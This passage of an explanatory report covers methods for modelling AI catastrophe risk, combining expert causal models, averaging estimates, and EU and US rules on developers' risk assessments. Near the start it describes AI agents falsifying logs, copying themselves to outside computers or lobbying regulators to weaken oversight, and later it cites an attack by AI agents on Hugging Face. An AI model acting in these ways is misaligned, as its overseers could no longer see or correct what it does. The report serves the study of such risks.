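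The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by the engineer Nancy Leveson, simplifies this search to four needs. A controller has to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and be able to act. A company that runs AI agents senses their behaviour mainly through logs, so it could miss some of what they do if logs are falsified or an agent copies itself to an outside computer. The essay stresses that AI systems might also weaken their own overseers, for example by lobbying regulators, which would make further loss of control easier. Its author used one of Leveson's generic diagrams as a starting point for risk modelling at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024.

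An STPA diagram can show such a loop but gives no probability. Barrett and colleagues apply their version to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. That version does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself, or arrangements with no single controller.

System dynamics models feedback loops numerically by tracking quantities that rise or fall over time. Suppose 100 criminal groups are operating and the police can't yet pursue any of them. Each month, the number of groups beyond police reach grows by 10% as new groups form and falls by 15% as the police gain the capacity to pursue more of them. That number then shrinks by 5% a month, and the total, including groups the police can pursue, levels off at 300. If the police gain the capacity to pursue only 5% a month, the number beyond their reach grows by 5% a month without limit. The outcome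 depends on whether the police respond faster than the groups multiply, so a government might gain more by shortening its response time than by arresting a few groups now.

An agent-based model simulates individual actors who follow rules. Each simulated attacker could compare the available AI models every month and switch to the one with the weakest safeguards. Displacement then results from the attackers' choices, so the analyst doesn't have to specify it directly. However, the analyst has to justify every rule, and data on how criminals choose their tools are scarce. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based models as one way to address the problem that most current risk models are static. Another is to revise a simple static model often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough resources to do so.

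### Matching the model to the question

The model that suits one decision may be wrong for another. According to Jackson and colleagues, deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold requires a model that is clear near that threshold, while choosing between safeguards requires one that represents the causal pathways accurately.

Coverage matters more when the question is whether total risk is below a threshold. Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly risk of 1%, and a model of three scenarios gives 0.6%. This doesn't show compliance, because the scenarios the model leaves out could take the total over the limit. But if the three scenarios alone gave 1.2%, and the inputs were sound, the developer would be over the limit whatever the model left out. Even a model too incomplete to show compliance may be good enough to compare measures against those three scenarios.

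The number of parameters should be in proportion to the evidence. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Longer chains also accumulate errors. If an expert overestimates each step by 50%, the answer is 7.6 times too high after five steps and 58 times too high after ten. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants doubted extra detail was worth having while data are so poor, because it can make a result look more accurate than it is. Modelling the correlations between parameters can add parameters that are even more uncertain.

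The model must also be able to represent the proposed measure. A tree with a single box for "break-in" can't be used to evaluate an email filter, because the filter changes only one way of breaking in. A practical test is to write the measure as do(X=x), check that X is in the model, and list everything else the measure might change. If attackers' choice of method is on that list, the model needs a variable for it.

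The assessor should also check whether a different model structure would change the decision. In the water company example, the filter cuts the risk by 66% in the tree and by 38% in the causal model. A company that will buy the filter if it cuts the risk by at least a third can use the simpler tree, since both models support buying it. A company that requires a cut of half needs to know whether attackers would switch methods. More precise estimates of the 10% and the 20% would not help it decide.

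Sometimes it is better to require a fixed guarantee than to rely on a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue for doing the same with advanced AI, but note that its opacity makes strong guarantees hard to give.

### Merging experts' causal models

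If two experts each understand part of a pathway, one combined model would be more useful than two separate ones. But combining causal models is harder than averaging numbers. Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that no rule for combining causal graphs can satisfy a particular set of reasonable-looking requirements in every case. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern respond by merging only compatible models.

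Two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, one of them has at least as much information about its causes as the other. Roughly, this requires that:

- each direct cause in the less detailed model is also a cause in the more detailed one, with no other shared variable in between
- setting all the other shared variables to the same values gives the same result in both models

One analyst may draw an arrow from safeguards to harm, while another draws arrows from safeguards to dangerous answers and from dangerous answers to harm. If their equations agree, the second analyst has only added detail. A merged model then takes each variable's equation from the more informative model. It keeps every conclusion of both originals and can be used to study measures that act on variables from both models at once.

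Alrajeh and colleagues illustrate incompatible models with an example in which an aid agency asks two experts what causes famine. Both believe that low rainfall reduces crop yields and that poor yields lead to famine. Expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. Expert 2 thinks that conflict causes famine directly and does not affect yields. Their models can't be merged because they disagree about the causes of two variables they share, crop yields and famine. If the agency could restore the harvest but not end the conflict, expert 1 would expect the conflict to have no further effect on famine, while expert 2 would expect it to keep causing famine.

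A third expert agrees with expert 2 but adds that government corruption causes the conflict. Their models are compatible. Alrajeh and colleagues suppose the agency has 40% confidence in expert 1, 60% in expert 2 and 50% in expert 3. They treat these confidence levels as independent, calculate the probability of each combination of experts being right, and discard the contradictory combinations.

| Who is right | Calculation | Weight after rescaling |
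|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

Reducing corruption could prevent famine only if expert 3 is right, which has a probability of 54%. Ending the conflict could help in all four cases, either directly or through the harvest. The agency can therefore act on the conflict without deciding which expert is right.

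The weights are less reliable than they appear in the table. Experts who trained together or read the same studies tend to be right or wrong together, so their chances of being right are not independent. The calculation also discards the possibility that all three are wrong, which had a 12% probability before rescaling.

Some conflicts arise only because the experts studied different things. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) describe two experts on a chemical reaction between substances A and B. Expert 1 knows that the reaction needs 9 units of A and B combined in freezing conditions, 5 in cool conditions and 4 in hot ones. Expert 2, who studied how B forms, knows that freezing adds 2 units of B but assumes that the reaction always needs 5 units.

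Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by recording which possible causes each expert considered. Expert 2 never considered whether temperature affects the reaction directly, so the merged model uses expert 1's equation for the reaction and expert 2's for the production of B. Suppose there is 1 unit of A and 2 of B. Expert 2 would recommend freezing, which raises the total from 3 to 5, but the merged model predicts no reaction because the total has to reach 9 in freezing conditions. A cybersecurity specialist and an AI researcher could easily make similar mistakes about an AI-assisted attack, each overlooking a cause the other considered.

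If two models still conflict, Alrajeh and colleagues suggest splitting them into parts and merging the parts that agree. In their example, two experts on radicalisation in prisons disagree about what causes disorder, but their accounts of how prisoners come into contact with radical groups are compatible. The authorities can use the merged part to find measures that would reduce this contact under both models.

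### Averaging the estimates

When models can't be merged, an assessor can average their results. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data:

P(harm | data) = Σₖ P(harm | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)

The weight of model Mₖ comes from Bayes' rule:

P(Mₖ | data) = P(data | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(data | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)

If three model families put the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their equally weighted average is 3.7%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the highest estimate. Better evidence on whether the 10% family is right would therefore improve the average more than any refinement of the other two.

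If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the weight of each family changes according to how probable it made that record:

| Yearly risk in the family | Probability of ten years without a catastrophe | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 44% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 40% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 16% |

The average falls only to about 2.0%, and more than three-quarters of it still comes from the highest estimate.

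Compounding the average annual risk across families overstates the risk over longer periods. The average of 3.7% compounds to 31% over ten years, but the three families give ten-year risks of 1.0%, 9.6% and 65.1%, which average 25%. Compounding the average treats each year as a fresh draw from the three families, whereas the same family, if any, is right throughout.

The result of equal weighting also depends on how the assessor counts models. If another team contributes a slightly different version of the 0.1% family, weighting all four models equally lowers the average from 3.7% to 2.8%, with no new evidence about the risk. Closely related models should share one family's weight.

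### When none of the models is right

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, as *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out. Few people would claim that about a model of AI and society. Statisticians call a setting "M-open" when the true process is not among the candidates. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) notes that averaging can then put nearly all of its weight on a few models, in effect selecting a model instead of combining several.

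Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend a method that drops the assumption. Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible. It leaves out one observation at a time, has each model predict it from the rest, and looks for the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, adding up to 1, that maximise

Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × P(yᵢ | the other observations, Mₖ) ).

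The logarithm heavily penalises a combination that gives a low probability to something that happened.

In the earlier example, AI agents breached a barrier in 50 of 100 tests, and Ana, who considered only breach rates of 20% and 70%, became almost certain of 70%. Stacking instead gives 60% of the weight to the 70% model and 40% to the 20% model, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, the observed rate. The combination predicts well even though neither model is true.

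But stacking needs observed outcomes, so it is unsuitable for catastrophes that have never happened. If an assessor used it on the three families after ten years without a catastrophe, it would give all the weight to the 0.1% family, which predicts such years best. The estimate would fall from 3.7% to 0.1%, whereas Bayesian averaging lowered it only to 2.0% on the same record. Stacking is therefore better suited to early steps with plenty of data, such as how often filters catch phishing emails, than to the final harm. It also chooses weights for accurate prediction, and a combination that predicts accurately can still be wrong about the effect of a measure.

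An assessor can also report the range of estimates, here 0.1% to 10% a year, instead of averaging them, and state the assumption that separates the families. Readers can then see that the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred and why, which a single figure of 3.7% hides. The range covers only the families that somebody thought to build, so it is not a confidence interval, and adding another model could widen it.

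### Evidence from other fields

Epidemiologists have tested what using several models adds to using one. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, gave 16 research groups the same problem from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which an American county of about 100,000 people had closed its non-essential workplaces and had to choose when to reopen them. It could reopen them at once, two weeks after the peak, when cases fell to 5% of the peak, or not for six months. The groups produced 17 models.

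The models' projections varied widely in size, but the models mostly ranked the four options in the same order. All of them projected the most infections under immediate reopening. In the combined projection, which gave each group equal weight, the median number of infections over six months was 82% lower with continued closure (8,527) than with immediate reopening (48,100).

Individual models were overconfident, and each tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined projection. This matters when the danger is exceeding a limit. The median peak in hospital patients was similar whether the county stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak, but the probability of needing more than its 200 beds was 11% if it stayed closed and 34% if it reopened.

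The groups worked in two rounds, with an anonymous comparison and a discussion in between. In the first round, they disagreed even about how many days workplaces would be shut if they never reopened, because they had started counting from different dates. The discussion cleared up that confusion, but scientific differences remained. Shea and colleagues later compared the projection with 84 similar counties that had stayed closed. The median number of deaths in those counties was 48, against a projection of 73, and half of the projected outcomes lay between 12 and 228.

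Weather forecasters can check their combined forecasts every day. Jackson and colleagues report that Bayesian model averaging has given forecasters both narrower ranges than the unprocessed set of models and well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

Climate scientists also use Bayesian model averaging, according to Jackson and colleagues, but they have to wait decades to see how a projection turned out. A projected temperature can be wrong because the model misrepresents how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. In the second case, the model may still correctly predict the effect of a given cut in emissions. Models of AI risk might similarly predict the effect of a safeguard better than the overall probability of harm, but nobody has a set of past cases to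 test this.

### When models agree on the best measure

*Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* cites similar results for Ebola, where projections of the epidemic varied greatly but estimates of the relative effectiveness of control measures were close. Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of agreement to be useful for AI, where two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same safeguard higher.

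Suppose a government is comparing three measures against AI-assisted attacks on essential services: securing AI models against theft, screening the people who use them, and helping the services repair software flaws faster. The table gives the yearly risk of catastrophe under four model families, again with invented numbers.

| Family | No measure | Secure models | Screen users | Faster repairs |
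|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Medium risk | 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| High risk | 10% | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| Substitution | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |

The first three families' estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold, but all three rank the measures in the same order, with securing models first and faster repairs last. If the measures cost the same and the government can afford only one, it doesn't need to know which of the three families is right.

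It does need to know in order to decide whether to act at all. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and securing models would cost $300 million a year. Securing them would prevent an expected $60 million of damage a year in the low-risk family, $500 million in the medium-risk family and $7 billion in the high-risk family, so it is worth the price only in the last two.

In the substitution family, attackers can get equally good help from AI models that anyone can download. Theft and screening then make no difference, and faster repairs become the best measure. The other three families agreed because they all assumed that attackers depend on the protected AI models. Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions agree, but this holds only if the models differ in the assumption that matters. The COVID-19 models probably agreed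 partly because nearly all epidemiologists accept that less contact between people means fewer infections. Researchers have no shared understanding as secure as this of how attackers would respond to a safeguard.

Rankings also depend on the goal. The four reopening options ranked in exactly the opposite order for days of closed workplaces as they did for infections, and no option did well on both. The 17 models could show that trade-off, but the county's officials had to decide how much economic loss to accept.

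### Choosing a measure that holds up under every model

When the rankings conflict, the government can look for a measure that does acceptably under all four families, but it has to define "acceptably". One rule is that the measure must cut the risk by at least 10% in every family. Only faster repairs meet this rule, with cuts of 10%, 20%, 10% and 40%. The other two measures do not cut the risk at all in the substitution family.

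Another rule is to choose the measure whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the extra risk that remains when the government doesn't choose the best measure for the family that turns out to be right. Securing models is best in three families, and its greatest regret is 2 percentage points, in the substitution family. The greatest regret is 5 points for screening users and 6 for faster repairs, both in the high-risk family. By this rule, the government should secure the models.

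The rules disagree because the first treats cutting a small risk by a tenth the same as cutting a large risk by a tenth, while the second counts percentage points and so gives most weight to the families with high risks. Neither rule requires a probability for each family, which is useful if nobody can defend one. But an extreme family can dominate the regret rule even if hardly anyone believes it, so the government still has to decide which families are plausible enough to include.

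A large enough budget could fund both secure models and faster repairs. If the two don't interfere with each other, the combination satisfies the first rule and has no regret relative to any single measure in the table.

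## Who builds, checks and revises the models

Somebody has to build the model families before a government can compare them in this way, and AI companies hold much of the information required. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require these companies to assess severe risks themselves and report what they find.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk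 obligations.

In the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, requires a company to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, build on the scenarios it has written for each risk, and take into account what it has learned from tests, past incidents and other sources. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. A causal graph would fit that description, but so would a written list of steps. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm, but a label such as "moderate" counts as an estimate.

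The glossary also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, but it doesn't list any methods that qualify. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. The Future Society, a policy organisation, argues that the community of experts has to determine this through a continuing process. Until it does, a company that uses event chains and a rival that uses Bayesian networks can both claim to be at the forefront, though each must be able to justify its choice if the Commission's AI Office asks.

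One reporting rule requires more than Measure 3.3 does. Before releasing a model, a company must send the AI Office a report that compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. That comparison is a question about contraction, so the company can't answer it without assuming which probabilities the safeguards leave unchanged. The Code doesn't require the company to state those assumptions separately, although it requires a general account of uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

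The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and have a company restrict or withdraw a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will use these powers when technical discussions with a company are not enough. Checking a risk model takes skilled staff, but a report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

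California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that makes few precise commitments is therefore harder to fine.

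New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article from the legal publisher Mondaq. Neither state law prescribes a method of risk modelling.

### What developers publish

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each criterion, a framework received 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 50% if it addressed it moderately well and 100% if it met the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored each area and two others checked the scores for consistency.

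The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%. Meta describes threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent and says it maps the causal pathways that could lead to it. xAI sets out five steps through which someone could use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon.

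No developer published a probability or a severity score for any of its risk models. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms, but not of pathways, from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, apparently without connecting the result to any scenario. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Ten of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on tracking outside conditions, such as attackers' abilities. Many of the numbers in a risk model depend on these conditions.

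These scores cover only published documents, and a company could have good models that it hasn't published. The scorers also have a stake in the subject because they work for SaferAI, which developed the method of turning test scores into expected losses and helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check their judgements.

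In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored. The news site Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy includes regular risk reports, which could in principle contain the modelling that the older frameworks lacked.

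### Separating builders from auditors

In the simplest division of labour, developers build the models, since they know most about their own systems, and others check them. Touzet and colleagues suggest that independent experts audit the developers' models and that regulators then compare the results with a fixed risk tolerance before certifying a release. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants wanted developers to supply at least a baseline model, which outside evaluators could test, challenge or extend with their own information.

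An auditor who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Participants said that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research. Evidence from pollution control supports this idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Auditors of AI risk models would have a harder job, because nobody can check their verdicts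 by direct measurement, as they can with factory emissions.

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem, because banks use their own models to measure their risks. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the builders validate them, monitor their performance and compare their predictions with outcomes. The central principle was "effective challenge", which requires reviewers to have the competence to find a model's weaknesses, incentives to look for them and enough influence to get them corrected. Like all supervisory guidance, the document didn't have the force of law, as US bank regulators confirmed in 2021.

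Such a review failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Traders in one of the bank's offices had pushed it over its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank then switched to a new model, which halved the office's estimated risk and removed the warning. Independent reviewers had approved the model but missed an error in a spreadsheet behind it, which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The error halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was. The office went on to lose about $6 billion.

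### Keeping a model up to date

Participants in the workshop thought it more practical to track a model's assumptions than to validate its final estimate. For each number, the maintainers would record the underlying assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. For example, they might record that 80% of attackers depend on protected AI models because freely downloadable ones are much weaker. When someone releases a stronger downloadable AI model, the maintainers could find every estimate that relies on that assumption.

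Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to revise a model, but they generally wanted new evidence to trigger revisions, rather than a fixed schedule alone. Triggers could include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a central assumption. A fixed schedule could leave a model out of date when conditions change quickly and waste effort when they change slowly.

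The EU Code combines the two approaches. A company must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for a model's safety, and update its report if one occurs. Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, even if they involve another company's similar model. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could have been a reason for several developers to revise their reports. For its most capable models, a company must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a log of changes.

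These revisions depend on people sharing information that could harm them. A developer that describes a dangerous scenario before it has a safeguard may help attackers, and the document may also be used against it in court. To avoid helping attackers, workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure would often be more useful to others than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. The Code has two tiers, with a full report for the AI Office and, where necessary, a public summary without sensitive details. However, outside researchers can't recalculate an estimate from a summary.

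For the second problem, participants suggested "safe harbour" rules that protect those who disclose risks in good faith. They also wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to collect reports, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. The Code doesn't go as far, but its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

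### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Better disclosure and review might have prevented problems with the nuclear industry's first large risk model, the Reactor Safety Study. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned the study from a team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary of the 1975 report compared reactors with other hazards, suggesting that an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 plants was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

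The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978, the group reported that the study's methods were sound and an advance on earlier work. But it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found the calculations hard to follow and the original peer review inadequate, and said the executive summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

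In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant drained away, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. The list of pathways was useful to engineers even though the overall estimate was unreliable. In 1995, the commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic analysis more widely, alongside its fixed safety requirements.

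Based on this episode, an AI regulator could require a summary to include the same uncertainty as the full model. It could also refuse to use an estimate until independent reviewers have traced the calculation from start to finish, which would have caught the faulty severity score in the bowtie model of loss of control. The regulator should also be able to reject a model's total and still act on the pathways.

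### Comparing independent models

If several teams model the same risk, someone has to compare their models. Workshop participants saw the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an appealing example. Research groups around the world run their own climate models on a shared set of experiments, and the panel, which runs no models itself, assesses the results together with other evidence. It reports projected warming separately for each scenario of future emissions, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, much as a pathway-conditional estimate takes its opening conditions as given.

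The panel doesn't have to adopt the models' average. In the latest models available for its 2021 report, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the world by anywhere from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Some of the highest results were hard to reconcile with the warming already observed. The panel used the temperature record, evidence of ancient climates and the physics of the atmosphere to arrive at a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

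A similar body for AI could begin by setting common scenarios, definitions and measures, so that differences between results would come from the models rather than the questions. It would need more independent modellers than now exist, and it would have no record of AI catastrophes to check their models against.

An AI panel would also face pressure from developers and from governments that want to lead in AI. The IPCC has faced similar pressure. Governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, and Jackson and colleagues report that its reliance on consensus has left it open to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates. They also report that the IPCC's outputs have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. A small group of specialists could work faster and resist some of this pressure, but it might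 struggle to win public trust or obtain companies' information.

### How a choice of structure can lower an estimate

A developer can get a low risk estimate without entering any false numbers, because the estimate also depends on what someone chooses to include in the model and to compare it with. Suppose that a regulator forbids any release that raises the yearly risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, and that three pathways to catastrophe never occur together.

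| Pathway | Risk after the release | Risk with only rivals' models available | Risk with no such AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Biological attack | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Loss of control | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Total | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Compared with a world without such AI, the release adds 2.3 points and fails. If the developer leaves out loss of control, the increase is 1.7 points. If it keeps all three pathways but compares the release with a world that has only rivals' models, the increase is 1.2 points. The release still fails with either change alone, but with both, the increase is 0.8 points and the release passes.

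A minimum list of risks can help prevent companies from omitting pathways. The EU Code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But each company chooses an "appropriate" number of scenarios for each risk. A regulator could let independent evaluators add scenarios and require companies to provide an estimate for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, which covers scenarios not listed.

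The baseline is harder to settle because it is legitimate to ask how much risk a model adds when rivals' models are already available. Suppose that the yearly risk is 1% if no capable model is available and 4% if at least one is. Two developers release equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the risk unchanged, but together they have added three percentage points. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's framework, and in Anthropic's before its 2026 revision, that allowed the company to take competitors' practices into account in this way. They warn that if several developers measure risk relative to one another, standards could fall across the industry. A regulator could require developers to compare their models both with rivals' models and with a baseline that stays the same when competitors release new ones.

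The Code lets a company skip some duties, such as outside evaluations, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already meets certain conditions. The new model must not score higher than the reference on the relevant tests, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. These small increases could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. Ten successive increases of 3% would raise the risk by about a third. Each reference model must have acceptable risk, which limits this drift, but the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable. Comparing every new model with the original reference would prevent the drift.

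Developers can also get under a risk limit by changing how they divide the model. If the limit is 0.8 points for each pathway, the cyberattack pathway in the table fails because it adds 1.0 points compared with a world without such AI. A developer could split it into attacks on power companies and attacks on water companies, which might add 0.5 points each, and both would pass. A limit on the total removes the incentive to split pathways. Splitting a pathway into more steps can also lower its estimated probability. An expert who gives one step a 50% chance may give each of three smaller steps 70%, for a combined chance of 34%. Auditors can test for this by asking other experts to estimate the undivided step, and by rerunning the model with a cause that the steps share.

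Finally, a developer can change its risk model or threshold after seeing an unwelcome result, as JPMorgan did. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests in July 2025. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test results were the reason. California's requirement to justify changes and the Code's log of changes both help. A stricter rule would require developers to run the old and new risk models side by side for a time and report both figures, so that a regulator can see how much of a fall in estimated risk comes from the change of model.

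### What public limits cost

All these rules work best with simple models. An auditor can repeat a short calculation and get the same answer, and the public can see whether a developer has passed. Jackson and colleagues expect a system with preset risk limits to need simpler and more repeatable models than a system for exploring how risks arise. But simple models tend to leave out interactions, such as attackers switching methods or one success attracting more attackers.

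Suppose a public formula adds up the risks from separate pathways and gives a yearly risk of 0.9%, just under a limit of 1%. Three teams build fuller models that include attackers learning from one another's successes, and get 0.8%, 1.4% and 3%. The formula leaves out this learning, which probably matters. But if the regulator used the fuller models to enforce the limit, whether a developer passed would depend on which team built the model. One compromise is to keep the formula and tighten the limit. The middle result of the fuller models is about one and a half times the formula's, so a limit of about 0.65% would allow for the learning. This adjustment would be right only on average, because the effect of learning will be stronger for some AI models than for others.

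Banking regulators reached a different compromise. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, found that banks' own models could give quite different results for the same assets. These differences could raise or lower some outlying banks' reported capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a 10% benchmark. In 2017, the committee agreed that a bank could use its own model, but that the result couldn't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula requires $100 million of capital and the bank's model only $50 million, the bank must hold $72.5 million.

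An AI regulator could similarly let a developer use a detailed causal model, as long as the model's estimate was at least a set fraction of the public formula's. This would limit the gain from choosing a favourable structure while giving developers some reason to model their systems in detail. But a developer whose estimate was already at the floor would gain nothing under the rule from a safeguard the formula doesn't count, such as better monitoring, even if it would prevent real harm. The regulator would therefore have to add safeguards to the formula as evidence about them arrives, which would make the formula more complicated.
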